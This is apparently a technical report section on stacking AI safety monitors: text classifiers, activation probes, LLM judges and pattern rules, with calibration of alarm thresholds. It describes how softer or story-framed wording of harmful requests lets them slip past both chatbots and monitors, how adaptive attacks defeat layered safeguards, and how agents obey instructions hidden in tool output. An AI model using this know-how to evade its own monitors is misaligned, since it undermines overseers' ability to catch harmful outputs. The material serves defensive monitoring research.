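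|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The second system improved on the first by using a better detector. It replaced two classifiers that read the request and reply separately with one that reads them together, and the rate of vulnerabilities fell by about half. This drop could be partly luck, since at the first system's rate, 226,000 attempts would turn up two or fewer vulnerabilities about one time in five.

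The last two rows come closest to testing the effect of adding the probe, but they provide little evidence about robustness. At the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none almost half the time. The last system also refused more traffic and protected a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4. Its 0.050% refusal rate includes correct refusals, so its false positive rate on live traffic should be at most about 0.050%.

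The saving in compute is much more certain. In the third system, the small text classifier processed all the traffic and used 77% of the compute, while the larger one processed about 10% of the traffic. A probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small text classifier. Replacing the small classifier with a probe therefore leaves 23% of the compute, and sending 5.5% of the traffic onwards instead of 10% nearly halves that. These two changes account for the whole drop from 27.8 to 3.5.

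By contrast, much of the earlier drop from 150 to 27.8 came from updating and better optimising the large classifier, not from using two stages. Those changes alone had cut compute to a third.

### Google DeepMind's probe and Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash on requests for help with cyberattacks. On their weighted error measure, Flash alone scored 2.04% and the chosen probe alone scored 2.64%. A cascade that sent 8% of requests to Flash had a lower error than either. They also report a cascade that beat Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost, but the error bars are wide, so the improvement in accuracy is much less certain than the saving.

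The two detectors do make different mistakes, as these results from the test sets show:

| | Probe | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |

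A cascade can use only some of this difference. If the probe gives a disguised attack a very low score, Flash never receives it. When the probe is uncertain, the cascade uses only Flash's verdict, even on known jailbreaks, which the probe detects better. Google could include the probe's score in the final decision, as Anthropic does, with almost no extra computation. Kramár and colleagues didn't test this, and it might work less well with Flash, which supplies only a verdict.

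The largest improvement in the results came from a better probe. A simple probe that averages its score over the whole prompt had an error of 6.18% and missed 99% of attacks inside very long prompts, because thousands of harmless words diluted the few harmful ones. The chosen probe scores stretches of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, which helped reduce the error by 3.5 percentage points, to 2.64%. No combination could have improved on Flash by that much, because Flash's error was already 2.04%.

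## Where monitors for harmful requests and actions miss together

Chatbots refuse many harmful requests on their own, so a monitor matters most for the ones the chatbot would answer. Karne tested seven monitors on those requests. The monitors missed many of them, and combining the monitors in simple ways caught few more.

### One request in three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks and used a language model to write three versions of each, which differ in how openly they state the aim. In one example, the indirect version asks how a character in a story might take financial advantage of an elderly neighbour. The direct version asks how to take money from an elderly woman without her noticing, and the blunt version asks for a plan to rob an old lady and get away with it.

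Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open chatbot from Google, received every version eight times. Karne counted a version as answered if the chatbot complied at least once. It answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer one, and these requests are the main test for the monitors.

Karne graded the answers against the original request to check whether the softly worded requests were simply milder ones, which the chatbot would be right to answer. For 297 of the 344 requests, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful. Two people also reviewed 100 sets of three versions. One judged that the request stayed the same in 97% of the sets, and the other in 100%. However, they often ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one, so the difference between indirect wording and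 the other two is better established than the full three-step scale.

Karne set every monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from public chats. At those thresholds, the monitors missed this many of the 344 requests:

| Monitor | What it examines | Requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 153 |
| WildGuard | Text | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 245 |
| Attention probe | The chatbot's activations | 259 |
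| Latent Guard | The chatbot's activations | 261 |
| Linear probe | The chatbot's activations | 270 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 321 |

Even the best monitor missed 44%. With a second chatbot, Qwen3-32B, the best text monitor missed 195 of 470 such requests, or 41%.

Llama Guard 3 and the chatbot's own refusals tend to fail on the same requests. Among the indirect versions, Llama Guard 3 flags 26% of the requests the chatbot refuses and only 4% of those it answers. The gap is much smaller for gpt-oss-safeguard, which flags 63% of the requests the chatbot refuses and 55% of those it answers. An ordinary benchmark would hide this problem. Llama Guard 3 flags 94% of the blunt versions, but the chatbot refuses nearly all of those anyway.

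### Simple combinations of the seven monitors

Karne then combined the monitors, keeping the false positive rate of the whole combination at 1%:

| Combination | Requests missed, of 344 |
|---|---|
| Best single monitor | 153 |
| Either rule, best of the 21 pairs | 163 |
| Mean rank, best of the 21 pairs | 133 |
| Either rule, all seven monitors | 184 |

The best pair under both rules is gpt-oss-safeguard with WildGuard. If each keeps its own 1% threshold, the either rule misses 108 requests and flags 1.8% of harmless messages. At that same 1.8% rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone misses 116, so adding WildGuard catches only 8 more requests.

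The difference between 153 and 163 is too small to mean much. The scores from gpt-oss-safeguard cluster so close to 1 that its threshold is within a hundred-millionth of 1, and rounding errors determine some of its verdicts. Between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next. Karne used the majority of three runs to get 153, and a separate comparison of thresholds in the same paper gives 162 for the same monitor. The mean rank's lead is larger, but it is overstated because it is the best of 21 results on the test data.

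Karne concludes that the monitors miss the same requests, and 15 of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than independent errors would predict. But correlation explains little of the best pair's poor result. Even with independent errors, the pair would have missed 149 requests, only four fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. The stricter thresholds that keep the total at 1% have a larger effect, because they make each monitor miss about two thirds of the 344 requests.

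The monitors could still share a strong weakness despite these results, because all 344 requests are ones that get past the chatbot when worded more softly. The correlation would probably look much higher on a test set that also included the blunt versions, which most of these monitors nearly always flag, as Eckhardt and Lee's model of shared difficulty predicts.

### Why softer wording lowers the scores

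Soft wording weakens the evidence in the scores but doesn't remove it. When Karne raised the false positive rate from 1% to 10%, WildGuard's misses among the 344 requests fell from 177 to 39. It would still have missed about 310 if its scores for these requests were distributed like those for harmless messages. Llama Guard 3 missed 272 at the 10% rate, which is much closer to 310.

Karne tested the effect of wording more directly by changing Qwen3Guard's activations. Karne first measured the average difference in activations between the indirect and blunt versions of a request, then added that difference to the activations for other indirect requests, without changing their text. Qwen3Guard flagged 100% of these requests after the change, up from 26%. A random change of the same size had almost no effect.

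This could still mean that blunt wording reveals more of the harm, so Karne repeated the test with a difference measured on 450 harmless requests, also rewritten at three levels. This difference raised the share flagged to 96%. Blunt wording therefore seems to push the monitor towards an "unsafe" verdict even when the wording contains no information about harm. This is one experiment on one monitor, and Karne treats it as support for the explanation, not proof.

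The same effect explains why probes on the chatbot's activations didn't catch the requests that text classifiers missed. Latent Guard's score is based on a signal in those activations that is usually higher for harmful requests. When a blunt request is reworded into a softer one that the chatbot answers, this signal falls by 3.8 times its standard deviation on harmless messages. In this case, the same rewording lowers the scores of both probes and text classifiers, even though they have different inputs.

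### Retraining one monitor

Karne also tried to improve Qwen3Guard by training it further on 450 of the 647 requests. The table shows the results on the remaining 197, including 105 indirect requests that the chatbot answers. In every row, the threshold is set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless messages.

| Added training data | Recall on answered indirect requests | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with alarming words flagged |
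|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

In the third row, all the indirect requests in the training data were harmful, so the monitor learned to treat indirect wording itself as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings largely fixed this.

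The last column shows the remaining problem, which is false positives on harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. To reduce these, Karne added 1,350 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data, but the monitor then lost all the recall it had gained on other benchmarks. Many of these examples were indirect requests on sensitive subjects, all labelled safe, and the monitor apparently learned to score that style as safe. A more careful version added harmless requests that contain alarming words, again in all three wordings, and penalised changes to the monitor's scores on harmless text. This halved the false positives in the last column to 4.8% and kept recall at 88%.

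Retraining a monitor helped far more than combining monitors. The retrained monitor in the last row of the table missed 6% of 88 held-out requests that the chatbot answers only when softly worded, while the best combination by mean rank missed 39% of the full 344. This comparison is biased towards retraining, because the same language model wrote the training and test versions in the same way. On 24 other sets of harmful requests, retraining raised the monitor's average recall only from 44% to 55%. Retraining Llama Guard 3 improved its recall on the held-out requests as much, from 5% to 90%, but it then flagged 30% of the harmless requests that contained alarming words.

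### Pattern rules and language-model judges

A set of text patterns works very differently from a language model, so it might miss different things. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested this on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might take, such as running a command or sending data to a server. Of these, 560 are labeled as actions a monitor should block.

The detectors were 174 pattern rules and four language-model judges (GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). The rules come from AgentTrust, the system of rules and a judge discussed earlier. Each detector could allow an action, warn about it, refer it to a human or block it. In Yang's main count, allowing an action or only warning about it is a miss, and referring it to a human is a catch.

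| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |

The error correlation φ on these actions is 0.43 between the two judges and about −0.02 between the rules and Opus. The rules miss more than Haiku does, but they combine better with Opus because they catch most of what it misses.

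A judge from another company doesn't offer the same benefit. Yang added a DeepSeek model on two of the three sets of actions, and its misses correlated with those of each of the other four judges about as strongly as the Claude models' misses correlated with one another.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Multiplying monitors' miss rates gives their joint miss rate only if their errors are independent, but people often justify adding monitors this way. Yang's measure, the number of multiplication-equivalent layers, shows how much of the predicted benefit a group of detectors provides. It is the number of independent detectors, each with the group's typical miss rate, that would have the same joint miss rate as the group.

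The typical miss rate g is the geometric mean, which for two detectors is √(p₁p₂). If n independent detectors each miss a share g of unsafe actions, they all miss gⁿ. Setting this equal to the joint miss rate and solving for n gives

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g).

For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 29/560, or 0.052:

n = −2.96 / −2.25 = 1.32.

For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119 and the joint miss rate is 7/560, or 0.0125:

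n = −4.38 / −2.13 = 2.06.

So the second judge adds about a third of an independent layer, while the rules add a full one. The value for the rules and Opus is slightly above 2 because they missed 7 actions together, fewer than the 7.9 expected if their misses were independent. Across all pairs of the original detectors, Yang found 1.21 to 1.57 layers for two judges and 1.80 to 2.13 for the rules with one judge.

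Like φ, this measure can mislead when the miss rates are very unequal. Suppose one detector misses 50% of unsafe actions, another misses 5%, and the weaker one misses everything that the better one does. Then g is 0.158 and the joint miss rate is 0.05, so n is 1.6 even though the weaker detector adds no catches. Yang therefore reports each result alongside the lowest n that the miss rates allow. That minimum is 1.00 for Haiku and Opus and 1.06 for the rules and Opus, so unequal miss rates do not explain the contrast between these two pairs.

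### Counting referrals to a human

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human, far more than any other detector. The results depend heavily on whether these count as catches:

| | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone misses | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Haiku and Opus both miss | 29 actions | 35 actions |
| Rules and Opus both miss | 7 actions | 7 actions |
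| All four judges miss | 5 actions | 19 actions |

GPT-5.5 is by far the most accurate judge under the first count but an ordinary one under the second. The four judges together miss fewer actions than the rules combined with Opus under the first count, but nearly three times as many under the second. Yang lists five conclusions that change with the count, and the advantage of pairing a judge with the rules instead of another judge isn't among them. With referrals counted as misses, two judges are worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, while the rules and one judge are worth 1.86 to 2.09.

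The right count depends on whether someone reviews the referred actions before the agent carries them out, and Yang's data include no human reviewers. A team with reviewers should also count the actions those reviewers wrongly let through.

### Why the results may favour the rules

Yang also wrote the reports on AgentTrust, the project that produced the rules and all three sets of actions. Its developers tuned the rules on one set of 300 actions. They wrote another 630 after releasing the rules, but whenever an action exposed a gap, they added a rule and kept the action in the set. The rules miss about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of these two sets. The third set has 189 actions involving cloud services, databases and other areas that the default rules don't target. The rules miss 46 of its 87 dangerous actions, or 52.9%.

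The number of layers doesn't show this weakness because it compares each pair with the miss rates of its own two monitors. A rule set that misses half of all dangerous actions, independently of the judge, still lets through half of those the judge misses.

Yang also tested the detectors on 558 dangerous code snippets from another team, and every detector did badly. With referrals counted as misses, the rules missed 431 snippets and the three Claude judges each missed between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 means the greatest possible overlap in misses and 1 means independence, pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19, and the rules paired with one judge scored 0.43 to 0.49. On Yang's own actions, the rules and a judge scored 0.86 to 1.10. So on the outside snippets, a judge's misses overlapped less with the rules' misses than with another judge's, but the rules and the judges were still well short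 of independent.

Even the result on Yang's own actions doesn't establish independence. With only seven joint misses, the 95% confidence interval for the rules and Opus runs from 1.72 to 2.48 layers. Yang specified in advance what would count as evidence of independence, and none of the four pairs of the rules with a judge met that standard.

The comparison also leaves the false positive rates unequal. In the two newer sets, the rules wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions, and none of the four original judges flagged more than one of those 17. Flagging an action when either the rules or the judge flags it therefore adds almost all of the rules' false alarms to the judge's. Some of the extra catches may come just from raising more alarms.

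In the main test, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 4 of 379 harmless ones. When Yang repeated the test with the older Sonnet 4.6, it missed 21 but wrongly flagged 76. An earlier run recorded under the same older version had 38 misses and 6 false alarms, so even the way the team submits actions to a judge may shift its effective threshold. The difference between rule pairs and judge pairs remained despite these changes, but weights fitted to one run might not suit the next.

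### Better rules that caught nothing new

Yang tested a package of extra rules for cloud services, which cut the rules' miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%. For a combined system, it matters whether the new rules catch actions that the judges miss. For each of the four possible trios of the four judges, Yang counted the actions that all three judges missed and the rules caught. The four counts added up to 31 both with and without the new rules, or 86 if referrals count as misses.

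The new rules caught 17 more dangerous actions among the 189 that the original rules didn't target, but all four judges had already caught all 17. Because the rules improved on actions that were easy for the judges, the rules' misses became more correlated with the judges' misses, while the number of joint misses stayed the same. A crude list of 50 patterns, which misses 85.7% of dangerous actions on its own, added two catches by the same count.

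Another package of rules might have done better, but this one shows why a detector's own miss rate is a poor guide to its value in a combination. A team choosing between two detectors should count the unsafe items each one catches that the existing system misses, at the same overall false positive rate.

### Three questions about joint failure

Neither Karne nor Yang studied an attacker who adapts to the monitors. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did, and they separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

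| Question | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Are the same harmful tasks possible despite either detector? | Writes a different prompt for each detector |
| Does the same input defeat both detectors? | Sends one prompt to both |
| How often does an attack on the whole system succeed? | Designs prompts against all the detectors together |

Suppose an attacker can get a chatbot to do 70 of 100 harmful tasks when only detector A is running, and the same 70 when only detector B is running. Suppose also that B catches every prompt that gets past A, and A catches every prompt that gets past B. The detectors then fail on the same tasks but never on the same prompt. The attacker might still find new prompts that get past both.

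Alotaibi and Ahmed studied seven safeguards on two small open chatbots, using 100 harmful tasks. The safeguards included text filters, two probes, and a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify requests and replies. Some of the others changed the prompt or the chatbot's instructions instead of only scoring the text.

When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately, the attacks tended to succeed on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.49 to 0.65 for pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model. This doesn't show that the safeguards share a weakness, because repeated attacks on the first chatbot with no safeguard also tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.62 between runs. No pair of safeguards exceeded that average by more than 0.026, which is much less than the uncertainty in either figure.

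Much of the correlation comes from shared difficulty, since the chatbot does some harmful tasks far more readily than others. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each task succeeded without safeguards, the average correlation between safeguards fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On the second chatbot, which refuses more often, it fell only 34%. In a similar analysis of pairs of judges, Yang attributed between 32% and 62% of their excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on how difficulty was measured. Shared difficulty matters in both studies, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how much.

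Alotaibi and Ahmed then gave the same 800 attack prompts to every safeguard. One text filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, leaving the chatbot's replies unchanged. Four of the seven safeguards changed nothing on at least 96% of the prompts. Two detectors can therefore be perfectly correlated because both are inactive at their thresholds, even if their scores differ. Including the unprotected chatbot in the comparison makes such cases visible.

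Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together let 57% of attacks succeed, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. Attacking each safeguard separately and counting only the tasks where all six attacks succeeded would have given an estimate of 47%. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs of safeguards, and this method underestimated the attack success rate for each pair by 7 to 9 percentage points.

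They attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but chance in the attacks could explain much of it. An attack that succeeds on 74% of tasks doesn't succeed on the same 74% each time. With a correlation of 0.62 between runs, two attacks on the unprotected chatbot would both succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67%

of tasks. Requiring success in two runs thus lowers the estimate from 74% to 67% before anyone adds a safeguard. For the pair of probes, which only score the prompt and can't interfere with each other, the method gave 67% and the real figure was 75%.

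Interactions between the safeguards better explain the false alarms. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of harmless requests were refused by at least one of them, but all seven together refused 83%. Some safeguards change the prompt or the chatbot's behaviour, which can cause refusals that no safeguard causes alone. Detectors that only pass scores to a second classifier avoid this problem.

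The results also depend on the attack. The guard model let through 3% of attacks with one method and 19% with another, although the second method tried far fewer prompts. A second classifier trained only on examples of the first method would probably rely too heavily on the guard model. Both chatbots are small and several years old, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

### What training might still recover

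None of the three studies trained a second classifier on the monitors' scores. Karne tested the either rule and an unweighted average of ranks. Yang compared verdicts, and Alotaibi and Ahmed tested systems in which any safeguard could block a request. Their results therefore show limits on votes, alarms and plain averages on these data, but not on every form of stacking.

Karne's pairs give some reason to think that learned weights would help. The mean rank, which weights both monitors equally, beat the better monitor alone in seven of the 21 pairs, the same seven in which the two monitors' individual misses differ by 25 or fewer. It did worse than the better monitor in the other 14. The mean rank also did worse than the either rule in all six pairs that included Llama Guard 3, the weakest monitor, but did better in 13 of the other 15. Learned weights could reduce Llama Guard 3's influence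 and keep the benefit of combining graded scores.

A second classifier might also correct for wording. Before retraining, Qwen3Guard flagged 1.4% of harmless requests in their original wording and 0.6% of the same requests in indirect wording. So wording also appears to affect scores on harmless requests, which makes it partly shared noise. With a separate score for explicitness, the second classifier could subtract some of this effect, as in the earlier example with technical language. Nobody has tested this on Karne's requests, and an attacker could try to exploit the correction.

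The verdicts in Yang's data already have four levels. If two judges only warn about an action, Yang counts it as a joint miss, but a second classifier could learn that two warnings justify blocking it. The judges also rated each action on five kinds of risk, and the classifier could use those ratings too.

The prospects look worse for one of the probes that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested. It blocked 89 of 100 harmful prompts in their plain form. After the attack, all 300 prompts scored below its threshold, in the range where harmless prompts usually score. Giving that probe more weight, or lowering its threshold slightly, would catch few of them.

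Karne has released the monitors' scores on the 647 requests, and Yang has released every detector's verdict on the 1,119 actions. Other researchers could use these to compare a trained second classifier with the simple rules, as long as they keep all versions of a request in the same fold.

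## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the combination

A trained second classifier gives each reply one combined score, and the system blocks the reply if that score reaches a threshold, which training doesn't set. The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and on the traffic the system handles.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose missing an unsafe reply is as bad as wrongly blocking 100 safe ones. If p is the probability that a reply is unsafe, the expected harm, counted in wrongly blocked safe replies, is 100 × p for letting it through and 1 − p for blocking it. Blocking does less expected harm once p exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. The chemistry reply has a 2.2% chance of being unsafe if its three detectors err independently, so the system should block it in that case. If they all reacted to the same word, the chance is 0.2% and the system should let the reply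 through.

Human review is a third option. If the loss from a review is a fifth of the loss from a wrongly blocked reply, and the reviewer is always right, review has the lowest expected loss whenever p is between 0.2% and 80%. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) uses two thresholds in this way to check answers. A logistic regression combines a verifier's score with a measure of agreement among the model's outputs. The system accepts answers that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and refers the rest to a more reliable judge.

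A review budget is easier to work with when nobody knows p precisely. Suppose a service produces a million replies a day and its reviewers can check 500. The threshold is the score that 0.05% of the service's replies exceed, and the team can find it without labels. If one reply in 10,000 is unsafe, real alarms account for at most 0.01 percentage points of that 0.05%, so the false positive rate is between 0.04% and 0.05%.

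The ordinary replies have to come from where the monitor will run. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), a safety classifier run on ordinary prompts from five sources scored 62% of the creative-writing prompts as unsafe. A threshold that works for a customer-service chatbot could therefore be useless on a site for novelists.

The false-alarm budget must also apply to whatever a false alarm interrupts, such as an AI agent's whole task. If a task has ten steps, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40% if the alarms are independent. Depending on how the alarms are correlated, it can range from 5% to 50%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) therefore takes the highest score from each task's safe attempts and uses those maxima to set the threshold.

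### Conformal risk control

Like the weights, the threshold needs held-out data, because a threshold that flags 1% of the safe replies in the training data would probably flag more than 1% of new safe replies. Even a held-out sample of safe replies may, by chance, be unusually easy or hard to classify.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method that allows for this chance. To keep the false positive rate at 1%:

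1. Freeze the detectors and the second classifier's weights.
2. Collect n safe replies that played no part in training, say 999.
3. Give each one its combined score.
4. For any candidate threshold, count the replies that score above it. Call this number k.
5. Choose the lowest threshold for which (k + 1) / (n + 1) is at most 1%.

With 999 replies, k can be at most 9, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score. Adding 1 counts the next safe reply as a false alarm in advance.

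The method assumes that the calibration replies and the next safe reply are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The next reply is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It sets off a false alarm only if it lands in the top ten, which has a 1% probability. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) informally describes the assumption as calibration data being representative of the new case. *ReCIRC* (2026) adds that the data used to fit the scoring model must be independent of the calibration data, which is why the weights have to be frozen first.

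This 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. Almost half the time, a set of 999 replies will give a threshold whose actual false positive rate exceeds 1%. A stricter method keeps the rate below 1% with 95% confidence. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) traces this method to the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, which also picks one of the ranked scores as the threshold. The stricter method allows four false alarms among the 999 replies instead of nine. The average false positive rate drops to 0.5%, and recall in the example with two independent detectors falls from 42% to 32%.

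Both methods need a minimum number of safe replies before they can set any threshold:

| Highest acceptable false positive rate | Replies needed to meet it on average | Replies needed to meet it with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With fewer replies, the only way to meet the guarantee is never to raise an alarm. This happened in one of Gao's tests, which had only 23 independent safe cases for calibration.

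Conformal risk control can limit misses instead, by counting unsafe calibration replies that score below the threshold. With 60 such replies, a 10% limit allows five misses. But a single threshold can't keep both kinds of error as low as the team would like. In the two-detector example, limiting misses to 10% means flagging 20% of safe replies.

### When the calibration data stop being representative

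New users, new attacks and updated detectors all break exchangeability. If the total variation distance between the old and new score distributions for safe replies is t, the false positive rate can rise by up to t. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of scores. *CRC-Screen* (2026), which applies conformal risk control to screening DNA synthesis for hazards, estimates the distance from histograms and describes the estimate as coarse. For a monitor with a 1% false positive limit, a distance of just 0.02 would allow a rate of 3%, so the corrected guarantee is weak even when the shift is small.

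Gao tested monitors that predict whether an agent will obey instructions hidden in a tool's output. One used the visible history, one was a probe on the model's activations, and a stacked monitor combined the two. Gao used 100 safe cases to set each threshold so that, with 95% confidence, the false alarm rate would stay below 10%. On 75 safe cases from different tasks, the rate was 18.7% for the probe and 20.0% for the stacked monitor. The threshold calculation was sound, but it applies only if new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. If they had, the probe would have had a false alarm rate this high less than 0.2% of the time.

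### One threshold or a sequential test

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Schirmer and colleagues examined whether a monitor needs anything more elaborate than a threshold. In their threshold monitor, a verifier rescores an answer as the chatbot writes it, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a fixed threshold. They set the threshold by conformal risk control or by a stricter, high-confidence method. They compared both with two versions of e-valuator, which trains a separate model for each step and tests whether the whole series of scores looks more like a wrong answer than a right one.

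On maths problems, the high-confidence threshold caught about as many wrong answers as one version of e-valuator. The other version caught more at strict settings, but for one of the two chatbots its false alarm rate exceeded the permitted limits of 5% and 10%. The fixed thresholds raised their alarms earlier, about halfway through an answer. For harmful conversations, e-valuator caught the most on one dataset and the fixed thresholds caught the most on the other.

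The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of rule. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with the chatbot's own token probabilities, recall at a false alarm rate of about 30% fell from over 90% to about 50%, whichever rule they used. This comparison covered false alarm rates from 5% to 50%, so it is weak evidence about the much lower rates needed when harm is rare. They did not test a second classifier, but they suggest combining several signals as future work. Conformal risk control would work unchanged on a stacked score.

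### A fair comparison

A second classifier has to beat the best single detector, which the team should choose on validation data before looking at the test results. The team should also compare it with a plain average of the detectors' scores. Each of the three methods gets its own threshold, set on the same safe replies so that all three have the same total false positive rate, as in Karne's tests of monitor pairs.

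Gao's results show how much the choice of baseline matters. These are the recalls at thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5%:

| What the monitor predicts | Visible text | Probe | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| Whether the chatbot will refuse | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| Whether an agent will obey hidden instructions | 5% | 5% | 3% |

For refusals, stacking looks 11 points better than the text monitor but is no better than the probe alone. Its false alarm rate was also slightly higher than the probe's, at 2.4% compared with 1.8%. Combining the two clearly helped only on the high-stakes requests. AUROC would have been a poor substitute for these figures. In the test with hidden instructions, another probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts, but at the 5% setting it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

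The comparison should test every rule on the same unsafe replies and count both the replies that a new rule gains and those it loses. Suppose the best detector catches 60 of 100 unsafe replies and the second classifier catches 66. If the second classifier gained six and lost none, a difference this one-sided would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If it gained eight and lost two, the improvement would be the same size, but a difference this one-sided would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

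The team should also list the replies that every detector missed at its own threshold and count how many the second classifier caught. They should then read the rest to check whether the detectors share a blind spot.

Test replies often come from the same benchmarks as the training replies, which inflates the results of a trained rule more than those of a plain average. A harder test leaves one source out of training, tests on that source, and repeats this for each of the others. The results for each source need to be reported separately, because an average can hide a failure. In Gao's test with hidden instructions, the text monitor's false alarm rate at the 5% setting was 2.7% overall but 14% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack, where all its correct detections also occurred. Training and test data can also share individual requests. In the published refusal test, 207 of the 969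 requests also appeared in the training data, though removing them lowered the stacked monitor's recall only from 72% to 71%.

Removing one detector at a time shows which detectors the combination needs. The team has to refit the weights and reset the threshold after each removal, or the result will mostly reflect a badly adjusted rule. The team also has to test removing near-copies together, as well as one at a time. Suppose a system has two copies of one detector and a third that errs independently, all with d′ = 1.5. Removing either copy leaves recall at 42%, which could suggest that neither matters, but removing both cuts it to 20%.

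### What no misses in 100 items can prove

Suppose the second classifier catches all 100 unsafe replies in the test set. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of this result is (1 − m)¹⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% when m is 2.95%, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is still about 3%. Lowering the bound to 1% requires testing 299 unsafe replies without a miss.

The replies must also be independent. If the 100 items are rewordings of only 33 requests, and versions of the same request tend to succeed or fail together, the bound is closer to 9%. The bound applies only to replies like those in the test, which excludes any that an attacker writes after studying the monitor.

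### When a detector's scores shift

A vendor's update to a text classifier can make the combination perform worse even if the classifier itself is no better or worse. In the two-detector example, suppose an update lowers all of one detector's scores by one standard deviation. Its ranking of replies doesn't change, so its AUROC stays the same, but the recall of the combined score falls from 42% to 18%. If the scores rise by the same amount, the combined false positive rate goes from 1% to 5%. Resetting the threshold fully corrects a constant shift like this. If the update changes the spread of the scores or their correlation with the other detector's, the weights need refitting too.

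A probe can become less accurate when the chatbot is updated, because its input comes from the chatbot's network. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open chatbots, updated the chatbots and tested the old probes again. Storing the chatbot's weights at lower precision reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases, but common kinds of fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for private information were the most fragile, while the performance of those for refusals barely changed. In a smaller set of tests, realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired all 111 probes that needed it, without new labels.

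A team can catch many such changes by keeping a fixed set of stored replies and rescoring them after every update to a detector or the chatbot. For a probe, this means running the replies through the updated chatbot. Vendors may not announce their updates, so it also helps to watch the scores on live traffic. Leong compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a frozen reference sample and raised an alarm when the two distributions differed too much. In 87% of 800 simulated runs, the alarm went off after the change and did not go off on a matching stream without one. With a window of 100, the alarm went off about 40 items after the change on average.

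This method suits detector updates, which change every score at once, but it won't reveal a new attack that makes up one reply in 10,000. In one of Leong's simulations, the changed items had to make up at least 20% of traffic before the alarm detected them 80% of the time. The shift alarm also needs its own threshold, set using realistic traffic. When the threshold was set using uniform data, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on prompts from five sources. Recalibrating on that mixture of prompts lowered the rate to 2.6%.

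### When a score is missing

Leong asked three reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to rate the risk of 100 prompts from 0 to 1. With a limit of 16 tokens per response, none returned a valid score, because they used all 16 tokens on hidden reasoning and their replies were empty. With 500 tokens, each returned valid scores for 99 or 100 prompts and separated harmful from harmless ones perfectly.

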